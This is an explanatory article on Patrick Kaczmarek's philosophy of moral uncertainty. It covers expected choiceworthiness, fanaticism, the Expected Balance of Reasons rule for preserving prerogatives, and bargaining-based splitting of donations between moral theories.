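# Patrick Kaczmarek on Moral Uncertainty, Bargaining and the Long-Term Future

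## Patrick Kaczmarek and the problem of moral uncertainty

Patrick Kaczmarek is a moral philosopher who works on moral uncertainty, the position of a person who has to act without knowing which moral theory is correct. He also studies what people alive now owe to the dead and to those who may live later. He received his doctorate from the University of Glasgow in 2018. According to his profile at CRASSH, a humanities research centre at Cambridge, he has been a visiting scholar at the University of Pittsburgh and a visiting researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and he supervises students on the ethics of war for the University of Stirling.

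Several of his papers list his affiliation as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge group that studies threats to humanity's survival. According to his CSER profile, his day job is advising major philanthropists, and how a donor should divide her money is a recurring question in his later work. His most recent paper, from August 2025, lists his affiliation as the University of St Andrews. His interests overlap with those of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute (2018–2025), but its publication list, which covers staff, affiliates and outside contributors to its working papers, includes nothing by him.

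Kaczmarek's doctoral thesis, *A fairness-based astronomical waste argument* (2018), argued on grounds of fairness that humanity ought, to some extent, to prolong its existence. A year earlier, Kaczmarek (2017), in *How Much is Rule-Consequentialism Really Willing to Give Up*, had asked what a morality of generally beneficial rules would demand of people for the sake of human survival. He wrote his other papers on the future with SJ Beard, who published some of them as Simon Beard. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, replied to two philosophers who deny that the loss of good future lives is part of what would make extinction wrong. Kaczmarek and Beard (2020), in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, argued that ending the species would wrong the dead who made sacrifices for posterity. An undated draft, *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, defends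 that argument against a critic. Beard and Kaczmarek's *On Theory X and What Matters Most*, a chapter in a 2022 volume, assembles a theory of population ethics from the writings of the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit. Their *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, published in *The Monist* in 2024, makes a case for caring less about wellbeing the further in the future it lies.

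Kaczmarek's two papers on moral uncertainty both date from 2025. In *Moral Uncertainty, Pure Justifiers, and Agent-Centred Options*, Kaczmarek and Lloyd propose a rule that leaves a morally uncertain person some permission to do less than the best. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant treat rival moral theories as parties who bargain over a person's resources.

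### Uncertainty about facts and uncertainty about morality

Most uncertainty is about facts. Philosophers' favourite example is Miners, which goes back to Parfit and Donald Regan in the 1980s. A hundred miners are in one of two shafts, and a flood is coming. The rescuer thinks they are equally likely to be in either. If she blocks the miners' shaft, all 100 live. If she blocks the empty one, they all drown. If she blocks neither, water partly fills both and 10 die.

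Blocking either shaft saves an expected 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50 lives, while blocking neither saves 90 for certain. Almost everyone agrees that she should block neither. Oddly, she knows this is not the best act open to her, since blocking the right shaft would save ten more miners. She should still block neither, because trying to save all 100 carries an even chance that they all die.

So "should" has more than one sense here. With full knowledge of where the miners are, the rescuer should block their shaft, but given what she believes, she should block neither. Kaczmarek and colleagues call these the objective and subjective senses. They also borrow a "super-subjective" sense from Brian Hedden and Leora Sung, which takes account of a person's doubts about morality as well as about the facts.

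Someone can know all the relevant facts and still be unsure what is morally right. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) imagine Alice, who has £20. She can eat at a pleasant restaurant, or she can pay for four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Alice knows all of this, but she doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, so she cannot tell whether the meal is permissible. Similarly, a government may know exactly how much a carbon tax would cost people alive today and save future generations, but be unable to decide whether to adopt it because its members don't know how to weigh one group against the other.

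Catholic theologians argued over a similar problem from the sixteenth century onwards, but modern philosophers have only recently taken up the subject. In 2020, MacAskill and colleagues counted one earlier book and fewer than twenty articles that treated it at length.

The modern debate uses a few technical terms. A *credence* is a degree of belief in a claim or theory, from 0 to 1. The *choiceworthiness* of an option, according to a given moral theory, is the overall strength of one's reasons for choosing it. An option is *appropriate* if it is acceptable to choose it in light of one's moral uncertainty, whatever the true theory implies. MacAskill and colleagues define A as more appropriate than B if a rational and morally conscientious person with the decision-maker's options and beliefs would prefer A. This last term is needed because an inappropriate act can turn out to be right by luck.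 If Alice does something that every theory she takes seriously forbids, and it turns out that morality required it, her act was right but inappropriate.

### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

The leading proposal carries the arithmetic of Miners over to moral theories. Maximise Expected Choiceworthiness (MEC) is the rule that one should choose the option with the highest credence-weighted average choiceworthiness. If a person has credences p₁, p₂ and so on in theories T₁, T₂ and so on, and CW₁(A) is the choiceworthiness of option A according to T₁, then the expected choiceworthiness of A is

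EC(A) = p₁ × CW₁(A) + p₂ × CW₂(A) + …

and A is appropriate if and only if no other option has a higher total. MacAskill and colleagues defend a form of MEC as the default, and many of its supporters rest their case on the analogy with factual uncertainty.

Kaczmarek and Lloyd illustrate the rule with a moral version of Miners, in which a person divides her credence equally between two theories.

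| Option | T₁ (credence 0.5) | T₂ (credence 0.5) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| B | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 50 |

MEC selects B, which neither theory ranks first. This is moral hedging, and it looks sensible here because B is nearly the best option on both theories, while A and C are each a gamble on one. The result is also fairly robust, since B scores 90 whatever the credences and A overtakes it only when credence in T₁ rises above 0.9.

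The main rival is a simpler approach called My Favourite Theory, which is to act on whichever theory one has most credence in. Gustafsson, who has defended versions of it, notes that the name is disparaging. In the table above, a person who leaned towards T₁ by 51 to 49 would have to choose A, although A has no value according to T₂ and B is only slightly worse than A according to T₁. It is hard to accept that the stakes under the less favoured theory should make no difference. However, the approach needs no common scale for different theories, and it preserves whatever permissions the favourite theory contains. Kaczmarek and Lloyd acknowledge the second advantage but regard other objections to the approach as decisive.

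Some philosophers reject the enterprise altogether. Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, argues that a person's moral credences usually make no difference to what she should do, even in the subjective sense. On Harman's view, she should do what morality in fact requires, given her beliefs about non-moral matters. Otherwise, Harman reasons, people convinced of a vile moral view would be blameless for acting on it, which she denies. In one of her cases, Bob has promised to teach his daughter to drive. He is 90% sure that he ought to keep the promise, but after hearing some speeches he has a 10% credence that teaching a woman to drive is a grave wrong. If the wrong is grave enough, hedging would require him to refuse. Harman thinks he should teach her, and that his daughter would be right to resent a refusal. Brian Weatherson takes the same side in *Normative Externalism*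 (2019).

A related complaint is that people who hedge are not responding to the considerations that actually make acts right, so what they do lacks moral worth. In *Moral Hedging and Responding to Reasons*, Hicks replies that some moral reasons are suited to non-ideal agents, and that hedging can be a proper response to them.

Harman's verdict on Bob is easy to accept, but her view gives no guidance to someone who wants to do as morality requires and cannot work out what that is. The decision procedures are meant for such a person. Kaczmarek and Lloyd do not try to settle this dispute. They ask what the norms for moral uncertainty are like *if* there are any, so a reader whom Harman persuades will have little use for their answer.

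### Comparing stakes across theories

MEC adds together numbers from different moral theories, which makes sense only if the numbers are in the same unit. MEC therefore requires intertheoretic comparisons, which compare how much is at stake in a choice according to two moral theories.

The problem arises because, for many theories, only the relative sizes of the gaps between options are meaningful, as with temperature scales. Multiplying all of a theory's numbers by ten preserves its ranking of the options and the proportions between the gaps, so the new numbers describe the same theory equally well. But doing this to T₂ in the table above changes MEC's answer. Option B now scores 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 900 = 495 and option C scores 0.5 × 1,000 = 500, so C wins. One of these calculations can be ruled out only if there is a fact about how many units of T₁ make up one unit of T₂, as there is a fact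 that a difference of 1°C equals a difference of 1.8°F.

It is not obvious where such facts would come from. Harman mentions a person who has some credence in utilitarianism and some in Kantian ethics, and who could push one man in front of a train to save five. Comparing the two theories requires knowing whether letting the five die is as bad according to utilitarianism as killing the one is according to Kantian ethics. Hedden raises the same problem for two theories that look much more alike. Totalism holds that an outcome is better the more total happiness it contains, and averagism that it is better the higher the average happiness. If a policy lowers average happiness by a fixed amount while adding happy people, the loss according to averagism is the same however many people are added, but the gain according to totalism grows with their number. At any fixed exchange rate between the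 theories, averagism will therefore determine the verdict when the increase in population is small, and totalism when it is large. Hedden finds no rate that is plausible for increases of every size.

Kaczmarek and Lloyd blame averagism itself. It implies that making the sole inhabitant of one world slightly happier is exactly as good as making each of a hundred billion people in another world happier by the same amount. A theory that makes such comparisons can be expected to produce strange ones when compared with another theory. Following MacAskill and colleagues, they add that people make comparisons across moral views all the time. For example, someone who once thought stealing from big corporations was mildly wrong, and now thinks it is outrageous, believes more is at stake than they did before.

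The point about stealing is fair, but the everyday examples mostly involve views that differ in how heavily they weigh one consideration. They help much less with the utilitarian and the Kantian, whose theories differ fundamentally. Kaczmarek and Lloyd themselves say it is still up for debate how often theories are comparable in the required way. When they aren't, expected choiceworthiness is undefined and MEC gives no answer. Its defenders then turn to substitutes such as the Borda score, which gives each option points based on its place in a theory's ranking.

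### Fanaticism

Even if the comparisons can be made, MEC faces the problem of fanaticism, where a tiny credence in enormous stakes determines what to do. Kaczmarek and Lloyd illustrate this with a case involving two options.

| Option | T₁ (credence 0.999) | T₂ (credence 0.001) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| H | −100 | 1,000,000 | 900.1 |

MEC requires H, even though the person choosing is 99.9% sure that H is a bad option and entirely sure that G is a decent one. The remaining 0.1% credence in T₂ determines the result, and with these stakes any credence in T₂ above roughly one in nine thousand would be enough.

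One defence is that the alternatives are worse. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that anyone who avoids fanaticism must either permit passing up an arbitrarily large gain to prevent a tiny increase in risk, or deny that if A is better than B and B better than C, then A is better than C. Their result is about probabilities in general, not moral theories in particular. Kaczmarek and Lloyd also suggest that the fault may lie with the person's unusual credences, since even a good rule can give odd results when its inputs are odd. This second defence looks weaker. The aim was to avoid dismissing unlikely theories, and a credence of one in a thousand in a theory with vast stakes is not unusual for someone who takes moral uncertainty seriously.

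### Losing permission to do less than the best

Under common-sense morality, some acts are supererogatory, or good beyond what duty requires. People also have agent-centred options, which are permissions to do less than the best because of what they would have to sacrifice. In a case Kaczmarek and Lloyd call Self Sacrifice, a runaway trolley is about to kill five strangers, and a bystander can stop it only by putting her legs in its path and losing them. She is confident in a common-sense view on which the sacrifice would be admirable but not required. She also has some credence in a demanding view on which holding back would be seriously wrong.

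MEC's implications depend on how common-sense morality ranks the two acts. If it ranks the sacrifice higher, both theories favour the sacrifice, and MEC requires it. If it ranks them equally, any credence in the demanding view, however small, is enough for MEC to require the sacrifice. If it ranks keeping her legs higher, because her own interests count among her reasons, the result depends on her credence in each theory and how much is at stake according to each. MEC will then require either the sacrifice or the refusal, unless the two are exactly equal in expected choiceworthiness, in which case both are appropriate.

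Some supporters of MEC, including MacAskill and Ted Lockhart, take comfort in the last ranking because it can at least let the bystander keep her legs. Kaczmarek and Lloyd answer that this misdescribes common-sense morality, which permits her to put herself first but doesn't require it, so she would do nothing inappropriate by saving the five. A rule that averages a single number for each option cannot represent her freedom to choose either.

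## Keeping permission to do less than the best

Kaczmarek and Lloyd object to MEC's verdict in Self Sacrifice. They also object that MEC leaves a person free to choose only when her options happen to tie, even if she is almost sure that morality often lets her put herself first. They think a good rule should respond to that confidence. Some philosophers, including Frances Kamm, connect the freedom to put oneself first with the idea that people are ends in themselves, who matter even when they do not serve the best outcome. If they are right, a rule that denies this freedom to anyone with moral doubts, which includes most thoughtful people, takes away something important.

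Sung, in *Supererogation, Suberogation, and Maximising Expected Choiceworthiness*, makes a similar complaint using a case in which a person has the only kidney compatible with her sibling, who is dying of kidney failure. She is almost certain that she has no duty to donate, but MEC requires her to donate unless her own interests carry enough weight to release her, in which case it requires her to let her sibling die. Sung argues that a person's own interests can excuse her from an act but shouldn't prohibit it. Kaczmarek and Lloyd address the problem by distinguishing two ways in which a reason can be strong.

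### Requiring strength and justifying strength

A common picture of moral reasoning is a balance with two pans, one for the reasons to do something and one for the reasons not to. Tucker (2021) points out in *Weighing Reasons Against* that this picture assumes a reason helps make an act permissible only to the extent that it also counts towards requiring it. MEC makes the same assumption when it gives each option a single number.

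Kaczmarek and Lloyd give each option two numbers. Its requiring strength measures how far the reasons for it count towards its being required, and its justifying strength measures how far they count towards its being permitted. The second number is never lower than the first, since whatever morality requires it also permits. There are two tests:

- Morality permits option A if and only if the justifying strength of A is at least as great as the requiring strength of every alternative.
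- Morality requires option A if and only if the requiring strength of A is greater than the justifying strength of every alternative.

A pure justifier is a reason that adds to an option's justifying strength but not to its requiring strength. Kaczmarek and Lloyd take their example from Muñoz's *From Rights to Prerogatives*. They do not endorse Muñoz's theory and need to assume only that a reasonable person could have some credence in it.

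Muñoz wants a single explanation for the common beliefs that I may not throw you in front of a trolley to save five people and that you don't have to throw yourself. He suggests that you have the same right against yourself as against me not to be harmed. Consent waives a right, and anyone who decides to sacrifice her legs thereby consents to losing them, so she cannot deliberately violate her right against herself, and the right never forbids the sacrifice. But if she is unwilling, the right is still in force and she can cite it to defend her refusal. In Muñoz's example, Amanda can save a stranger called Bert only by crushing her own arm. If someone demands that she do it, she can reply that it is her body and she is unwilling to harm it, without having to believe that her arm matters more than Bert's life.

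Shelly Kagan had already considered deriving permissions from rights against oneself. On the argument he examined, it would be *wrong* for an unwilling Amanda to crush her arm, so she may refuse. Muñoz objects that the sacrifice is optional, never wrong, and that a prerogative must therefore be able to justify refusing without counting against the sacrifice.

Muñoz denies that prerogatives are reasons. He thinks a reason must be able to guide someone who hasn't yet decided, and Amanda's right lapses as soon as she decides to crush her arm. Kaczmarek and Lloyd call the same thing a purely justifying reason and include it in a calculation she makes before deciding. The difference is mostly terminological, because Muñoz agrees that prerogatives have weight. But it does affect what she can learn from the calculation. If refusing comes out as appropriate, she learns that she could defend a refusal,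 but she hasn't gained a reason to refuse.

### The Expected Balance of Reasons

Kaczmarek and Lloyd suppose that the bystander divides her credence equally between Muñoz's theory and Peter Singer's utilitarianism, on which she must do whatever has the best results. Saving five strangers has a strength of 5 on both theories. Her prudential reason to keep her legs has a requiring strength of only 1/2. To find the justifying strength of refusing on Muñoz's theory, they ask how many strangers would have to be in danger before she had to give up her legs. They assume ten, which they consider conservative, so refusing has a justifying strength of 10. On Singer's theory, requiring and justifying strength are always equal.

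| Option | Muñoz: requiring / justifying | Singer: requiring / justifying | Expected: requiring / justifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0.5 / 10 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 5.25 |
| Rescue | 5 / 5 | 5 / 5 | 5 / 5 |

Their rule, the Expected Balance of Reasons (EBR), averages each kind of strength separately and then applies the two tests to the averages. Option A is appropriate if and only if its expected justifying strength is at least as great as the expected requiring strength of every alternative. It is *uniquely* appropriate, meaning she should choose it, if and only if its expected requiring strength is greater than the expected justifying strength of every alternative.

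Here the bystander may refuse, since 5.25 is greater than 5, and she may also rescue the five, since 5 is greater than 0.5. With eight strangers on the track, the requiring strength of rescuing is 8, which is greater than 5.25, so she must give up her legs. But if Muñoz's theory grants a stronger prerogative that ends only at a hundred strangers, the expected justifying strength of refusing rises to 50.25 and she may refuse to save the eight.

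Kaczmarek and Lloyd give no general formula, but one follows from their numbers. Let p be her credence in the permissive theory, T the number of strangers at which its prerogative runs out, and n the number in danger. Refusing is appropriate if and only if

pT + (1 − p)/2 ≥ n

If T = 10, p must be at least about 0.47 with five strangers and 0.79 with eight. If T = 100, a credence of about 0.08 is enough with eight strangers. The left-hand side averages the two theories' limits, T for the permissive theory and 1/2 for utilitarianism, weighted by her credence in each. Her prerogative therefore shrinks gradually as her doubts about it grow, which is an attractive result. Under MEC, by contrast, the requirement jumps from one option to the other.

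For someone who has credence only in theories like Singer's, the two numbers for each option are always equal, so EBR gives the same answers as MEC. EBR therefore still recommends moral hedging in cases like the moral version of Miners.

### Other ways to amend MEC

Instead of using EBR, one could extend MEC to theories like Muñoz's by ignoring justifying strength and choosing the option with the highest expected requiring strength. Kaczmarek and Lloyd call this rule Maximise Expected Requiring Strength. In their counterexample, every theory the person believes in permits both of two options and agrees that one of them is supererogatory. The rule requires her to choose the supererogatory option, although she is certain that the other is permissible. The same problem arises in Self Sacrifice, where even a bystander certain of Muñoz's theory would have to give up her legs, because the requiring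 strength is 5 for giving them up and only 0.5 for keeping them.

Minimise Expected Wrongfulness avoids that result. A permissible option has a wrongfulness of zero. The wrongfulness of an impermissible option is the gap between its justifying strength and the highest requiring strength among its alternatives. One should choose the option with the lowest expected wrongfulness, so any option that is certainly permissible is also appropriate. Kaczmarek and Lloyd's counterexample gives two theories equal credence.

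| Option | T₁: requiring / justifying | T₂: requiring / justifying | Expected: requiring / justifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 / 20 | 10 / 10 | 15 / 15 |
| B | 0 / 20 | 11 / 11 | 5.5 / 15.5 |

Option A falls short of permissibility by 1 on T₂, while B is permissible on both theories. The rule therefore demands B, although the requiring reasons for A are on average almost three times as strong. EBR allows either. This example won't persuade everyone, since a conscientious person might well put avoiding any risk of wrongdoing ahead of doing extra good. Self Sacrifice is a better argument against the rule, because it shows the same demandingness that made MEC unattractive. Refusing has a wrongfulness of 4.5 on Singer's theory and rescuing has none on either theory, so the rule obliges her to give up her legs if she has any credence in Singer's theory.

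Sung proposes a different amendment, Discretionary MEC, which keeps a single number for each option but lets the person decide how much her own interests count, from zero to full weight. An option is permissible under moral uncertainty if it has the highest expected choiceworthiness at some weight in that range. The potential kidney donor may therefore donate or refuse. Sung mentions EBR as a rival view but does not argue against it.

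Sung acknowledges a limitation of her proposal. Suppose a man in a burning building will lose both legs if he waits for the fire brigade, and a passer-by can prevent this only by suffering something worse herself. The passer-by is nearly certain that the rescue would be heroic, but she has a small credence in utilitarianism, which forbids it because it increases the total harm. On Sung's account of choiceworthiness, common-sense morality treats two permissible options as equally choiceworthy. The small credence in utilitarianism therefore decides the matter, and Discretionary MEC forbids the rescue even if the passer-by gives her own interests no weight. Sung suggests that the passer-by might also have some credence in a "Selfless Utilitarianism" that counts only other people's welfare, which could outweigh her credence in utilitarianism.

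EBR can do better with such cases if Kaczmarek and Lloyd's numbers are changed slightly. They accept that, on Muñoz's theory, the bystander may give up her legs even to save a stranger's finger, which would be foolish but not wrong. But their table gives refusing a requiring strength of 1/2 on that theory, and a finger is presumably worth less than 1/2 on a scale where a life is worth 1, so their own test would forbid the sacrifice. Changing the 1/2 to zero removes the conflict and leaves all the verdicts above unchanged. If a finger is worth 0.05, EBR then allows the sacrifice to anyone whose credence in Muñoz's theory is at least 0.9, so a slight suspicion that utilitarianism is true no longer rules it out.

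Horton and Ross, in *Evaluative Uncertainty and Permissible Preference*, also think the dominant views are too demanding and leave no room for supererogation. On their view, an option is permissible for a person if it maximises expected utility relative to some set of preferences that she may permissibly have. If she may care especially about her own legs, but need not, both options in Self Sacrifice could be open to her. Horton and Ross also mean their view to cover indeterminate theories of value.

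### Where EBR permits too much

Under EBR, an option can be appropriate even when the person is certain that it is wrong. In the next case, she has equal credence in two theories.

| Option | T₁: requiring / justifying | T₂: requiring / justifying | Expected: requiring / justifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 10 / 10 | 0 / 0 | 5 / 5 |
| E | 0 / 6 | 0 / 6 | 0 / 6 |
| F | 0 / 0 | 10 / 10 | 5 / 5 |

T₁ requires D and T₂ requires F, so E is wrong on both. But no option has an expected requiring strength above 5, and E has an expected justifying strength of 6, so all three are appropriate. Kaczmarek and Lloyd find this surprising but not especially implausible. They point out that the agent is certain that moderately strong reasons count towards E's being permissible, but has only 50% credence that anything counts in favour of D, and likewise for F. They add that D and F are "super-appropriate",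 the equivalent of supererogatory under moral uncertainty, because the expected requiring reasons for D and F are stronger than those for E, so they are in a sense morally better.

The result looks worse in a concrete case. Suppose a donor is sure that she must give a large sum to one of two causes but cannot tell which. On both theories, the cost to her has a justifying strength of 6, which is too little to excuse her from giving. EBR nonetheless permits her to keep the money, because the theories disagree about which cause should receive it. If they had agreed, giving to that cause would have had a requiring strength of 10 and she would have had to give.

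The comparison with Miners does not help much either. In Miners, the option that is certainly not the best is *nearly* the best whatever the facts are, whereas here nothing counts towards requiring the donor to keep her money. Calling the donations super-appropriate acknowledges that they are better but still leaves her free to make neither.

EBR also inherits fanaticism from MEC. In the earlier choice between G and H, the two kinds of strength coincide, so EBR requires H, just as MEC does. Besides the defences of fanaticism already described, Kaczmarek and Lloyd cite Hayden Wilkinson's argument that anyone who rejects fanaticism must sometimes let her decisions depend on her uncertainty about how much value was realised in Ancient Egypt.

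Pure justifiers add a further problem because they let a tiny credence create a permission. In this case the person has credence 0.999 in T₁ and 0.001 in T₂.

| Option | T₁: requiring / justifying | T₂: requiring / justifying | Expected: requiring / justifying |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 |
| K | −100 / 0 | −100 / 100,000 | −100 / 100 |

Both theories count strongly against K, and she is 99.9% sure that nothing justifies it. Yet K is appropriate, because its expected justifying strength of 100 exceeds 10. Population ethics has a theory of this kind, according to which there is a requiring reason to prevent miserable lives but a purely justifying reason to create happy ones (Teruji Thomas). K could be creating a vast number of happy people and one person whose life is not worth living.

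The formula for Self Sacrifice has the same weakness. If a theory's prerogative ended only when 100,000 strangers' lives were at stake, a credence in it of about one in 22,000 would let the bystander leave five people to die. If the prerogative had no limit, any credence, however small, would be enough. This is milder than ordinary fanaticism in one respect, because EBR doesn't require her to act on the unlikely theory. But anyone looking for an excuse could get one by giving a little credence to a sufficiently permissive theory.

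Kaczmarek and Lloyd repeat their two replies to fanaticism. The appeal to odd credences is no more convincing here, and the claim that the alternatives are worse has less support. The arguments they cite concern the pursuit of large but improbable gains, and Kaczmarek and Lloyd do not show that limiting improbable permissions would have equally bad consequences. Their remaining reply is that K is "suber-appropriate", or appropriate but much worse than the alternative, by analogy with acts that are bad but not forbidden. As they say, this makes the verdict easier to accept, but it still permits someone to choose K.

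### Exchange rates between theories

EBR also needs intertheoretic comparisons of both kinds of strength. Hedden's objection about total and average utilitarianism therefore applies to EBR as much as to MEC, as does Kaczmarek and Lloyd's answer that the absurdity lies in averagism.

In their own example, the verdict depends heavily on the exchange rate. Suppose five strangers are in danger, the prerogative runs out at ten, and all of Singer's numbers should be multiplied by some factor. If that factor exceeds about 1.11, refusing is no longer appropriate. An error of little more than a tenth in comparing the two theories would therefore reverse the verdict, and it is hard to believe that anyone could compare them so precisely. The stronger prerogative is much more robust, since Singer's numbers could be 21 times larger before the bystander had to give up her legs.

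Stefan Riedener has suggested deriving the exchange rate by working backwards from judgements about which choices are appropriate. Like Hedden, Kaczmarek and Lloyd reject this, because a morally uncertain person wants to get from her credences to a verdict about what to do, and with this method she would have to supply the verdicts herself.

When theories really are incomparable, Kaczmarek and Lloyd hope to borrow methods developed for MEC. One is variance normalisation, which rescales each theory's numbers so that they have the same spread across theories. They leave the details to future work. EBR's tests for permission and requirement compare an option's justifying strength with its rivals' requiring strength, so the two kinds of strength must be rescaled together within each theory to stay comparable.

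### Whether to buy the television

Kaczmarek and Lloyd apply their rule to a case from Tarsney's *Rejecting Supererogationism* (2018). Someone can spend $500 on a new television or give it to the charity GiveDirectly. She is sure that giving is either obligatory or supererogatory, and that buying the television is either forbidden or merely permissible. Tarsney argues that she is rationally required to give because giving *dominates* buying, meaning that it is at least as good on every theory she takes seriously and better on some. She might act against the balance of her reasons if she buys the television, but not if she gives.

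Tarsney concludes that people should give until giving more might no longer be for the best, all things considered. He thinks this would be a substantial share of income for a typical middle-class person in a rich country, though less than Singer demands.

Kaczmarek and Lloyd reply that Tarsney implicitly assumes that one number can represent the reasons for each option. They argue that, under the theory that treats giving as supererogatory, there are strong requiring reasons to give but also strong justifying reasons to spend the money on oneself. Buying the television may then be appropriate, although giving is super-appropriate and they would encourage it.

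It is a little unfair to charge Tarsney with an implicit assumption, because he discusses the distinction between justifying and requiring strength and argues that his conclusion holds despite it. He regards it as a basic conceptual truth that a person is rationally required to do what she has most subjective reason to do, meaning most reason given her beliefs. A theory might imply that she has no *moral* duty to do something too demanding, but he sees no reason to think that rationality must be undemanding too. He also thinks that appealing to demandingness at the level of rationality comes close to begging the question, because she is unsure whether such appeals are sound even in ordinary morality.

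EBR denies Tarsney's supposed truth, since it lets the agent buy the television when the balance of requiring reasons favours giving. Sung offers some support for this denial. She argues that people's intuitions about what can be required of someone who is morally uncertain are distinct from their intuitions about what morality can require. A rule for moral uncertainty that required the impossible would be a bad rule, even if people had already lowered their confidence in moral theories for the same fault. She thinks excessive demands are similar enough to impossible ones to be treated the same way.

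That makes it legitimate to count demandingness against a rule for moral uncertainty, but it doesn't refute Tarsney, who could accept the intuition and still think consistency matters more. Whether someone who sides with Kaczmarek and Lloyd may buy the television depends on how confident she is that giving is optional and how strong a prerogative she thinks she has. If she is nearly convinced by Singer and believes in only a modest prerogative, EBR may still require her to give the $500 away.

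## Bargaining between moral theories

EBR helps a donor work out how much of her money she may keep. It is less helpful for deciding where the rest should go, because it gives the same answers as MEC for theories as demanding as Singer's. Kaczmarek and colleagues start from this second question. In a case they call Torn Up, Jane intends to give away her fortune but cannot decide between two moral theories. One implies that she should spend it on deworming pills for children abroad, the other that she should support local soup kitchens. Each implies that giving to the other charity would be wrong.

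They find it intuitive that Jane should divide the money according to her credences. If she has 60% credence in the theory that favours deworming, deworming should get 60% of the money. They call this Proportionality, which means that the share of one's resources used as a moral theory recommends should equal one's credence in that theory.

Some large donors already do something loosely similar to Proportionality. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna promised to give away billions of dollars, and Open Philanthropy, the organisation that made grants for them, called its approach "worldview diversification". It spread its credence over several worldviews and gave some resources to each. The similarity is loose because a worldview combines moral positions with factual ones, and the shares needn't be proportional to credence.

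### Why MEC rarely splits a donation

Suppose that, per dollar, deworming is five times as choiceworthy as soup kitchens according to the first theory, and the reverse according to the second. If Jane spends d% of her money on deworming, the choiceworthiness of her donations is 5d + (100 − d) = 100 + 4d on the first theory and d + 5(100 − d) = 500 − 4d on the second. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, the expected choiceworthiness is

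0.6(100 + 4d) + 0.4(500 − 4d) = 260 + 0.8d

This is highest when d is 100, so under MEC Jane gives everything to deworming. That scores 340, while the 60–40 split scores 308. If her credence in the first theory fell from just above a half to just below it, she would give her whole fortune to the soup kitchens instead. MEC allows a proportional split only by coincidence, for example when all the options tie or when the returns to each charity diminish at exactly the right rate.

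A defender of MEC could answer that the urge to split is a mistake. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd mentions a parallel that seems to support this. Many investors spread their savings evenly over the funds their provider offers, so people offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four-fifths into bonds, and people offered the reverse often put four-fifths into stocks. Lloyd agrees that this looks like a bias, but reports that his intuition about splitting between moral theories survives reflection much better. His report won't persuade anyone who lacks the intuition, and Kaczmarek and colleagues accept that it is far from universal.

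They also question the analogy with factual uncertainty that many supporters of MEC rely on. One reason is that moral theories lack a common scale. A gambler can measure every outcome in dollars, but absolutist deontology only sorts acts into permitted and forbidden, while scalar utilitarianism only ranks outcomes as better or worse. Kaczmarek and colleagues would also rather look for the best compromise between moral theories than for the best gamble. Here they follow MacAskill, who has compared moral uncertainty to choosing for a group whose members disagree.

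The point about scales is the stronger of the two, because MEC often selects compromises too, as in the moral version of Miners. But it doesn't guarantee that a theory will get something in return for the credence one has in it. Kaczmarek and colleagues think their doubts leave room for a rival without refuting MEC.

### The moral marketplace

Their rival theory is Moral Marketplace Theory (MMT), which grew out of Lloyd's paper and another working paper, Plant's *Wheeling and dealing* (2022). The decision-maker imagines that each moral theory has a representative who owns a share of her resources equal to her credence in that theory. The representatives rank the possible uses of the *whole* pot exactly as their theories do. They can spend their own shares as they like or make contracts with one another, and they agree to a contract only if it makes each of them better off. If they reach no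 deal, each spends her own share as her theory recommends, and this outcome is the disagreement point.

In Torn Up, the representatives have nothing to trade, so Jane's money goes to the two charities in proportion to her credences. This result isn't independent evidence for MMT, because MMT assumes from the start that each representative owns a share proportional to Jane's credence in the theory they represent. Cases where a proportional split would be foolish are more informative.

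In a case called Procreation, Jane divides her credence equally between total utilitarianism, on which creating happy people makes the world better, and anti-natalism, on which creating people is gravely wrong even if they are happy. She can fund a fertility charity, which would lead to two extra births, or a contraception charity, which would prevent two. Malaria nets also have some value on both theories, but less than each theory's favoured charity. If Jane splits her money between fertility and contraception, the two donations cancel out. Yet each theory's representative does better by funding her own favourite, whatever the other does. Derek Parfit called this an Each-We Dilemma, in which each does the best she can individually, but together they do worse than they could have.

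A contract to buy nets instead would benefit both. There may be many mutually beneficial contracts, however, so MMT needs a way to select one. Kaczmarek and colleagues use the Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash. It selects the option *a* that maximises the product of the two representatives' gains over the disagreement point *d*:

(CW₁(a) − CW₁(d)) × (CW₂(a) − CW₂(d))

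Multiplying the gains favours equal divisions. A deal that gives each side a gain of 4 scores 16, while one that gives them gains of 2 and 6 scores 12, although the total gain is the same. Nash proved that only this solution satisfies four conditions:

- Rescaling a bargainer's numbers makes no difference.
- No available alternative is better for one bargainer and at least as good for the others.
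- Bargainers in identical positions do equally well.
- Removing an option that would not have won makes no difference.

Let f, c and m be the fractions of Jane's money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria nets. Kaczmarek and colleagues suppose that

CW₁ = 10f − 10c + 3m (total utilitarianism)

CW₂ = −10f + 10c + 3m (anti-natalism)

At the disagreement point, f and c are both 0.5, and the outcome is worth 0 under both theories. The product of the gains is therefore CW₁ × CW₂, which simplifies to 9m² − 100(f − c)². It is largest when m = 1, so all the money goes to nets.

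Unequal credences change the bargain. Suppose Jane has 60% credence in total utilitarianism and 40% in anti-natalism. Without a deal, fertility gets more money than contraception, and the outcome scores 2 on total utilitarianism and −2 on anti-natalism. The product of the gains is now largest when about 12% of the money goes to fertility and 88% to nets. The utilitarian representative keeps some funding for fertility because she had more to give up.

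### An earlier bargaining model

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, had already applied Nash's solution to moral theories. In their model, credences affect the theories' bargaining power, because the model raises each theory's gain to the power of one's credence in it and selects the option with the highest product. In MMT, credences affect only what the representatives own at the start.

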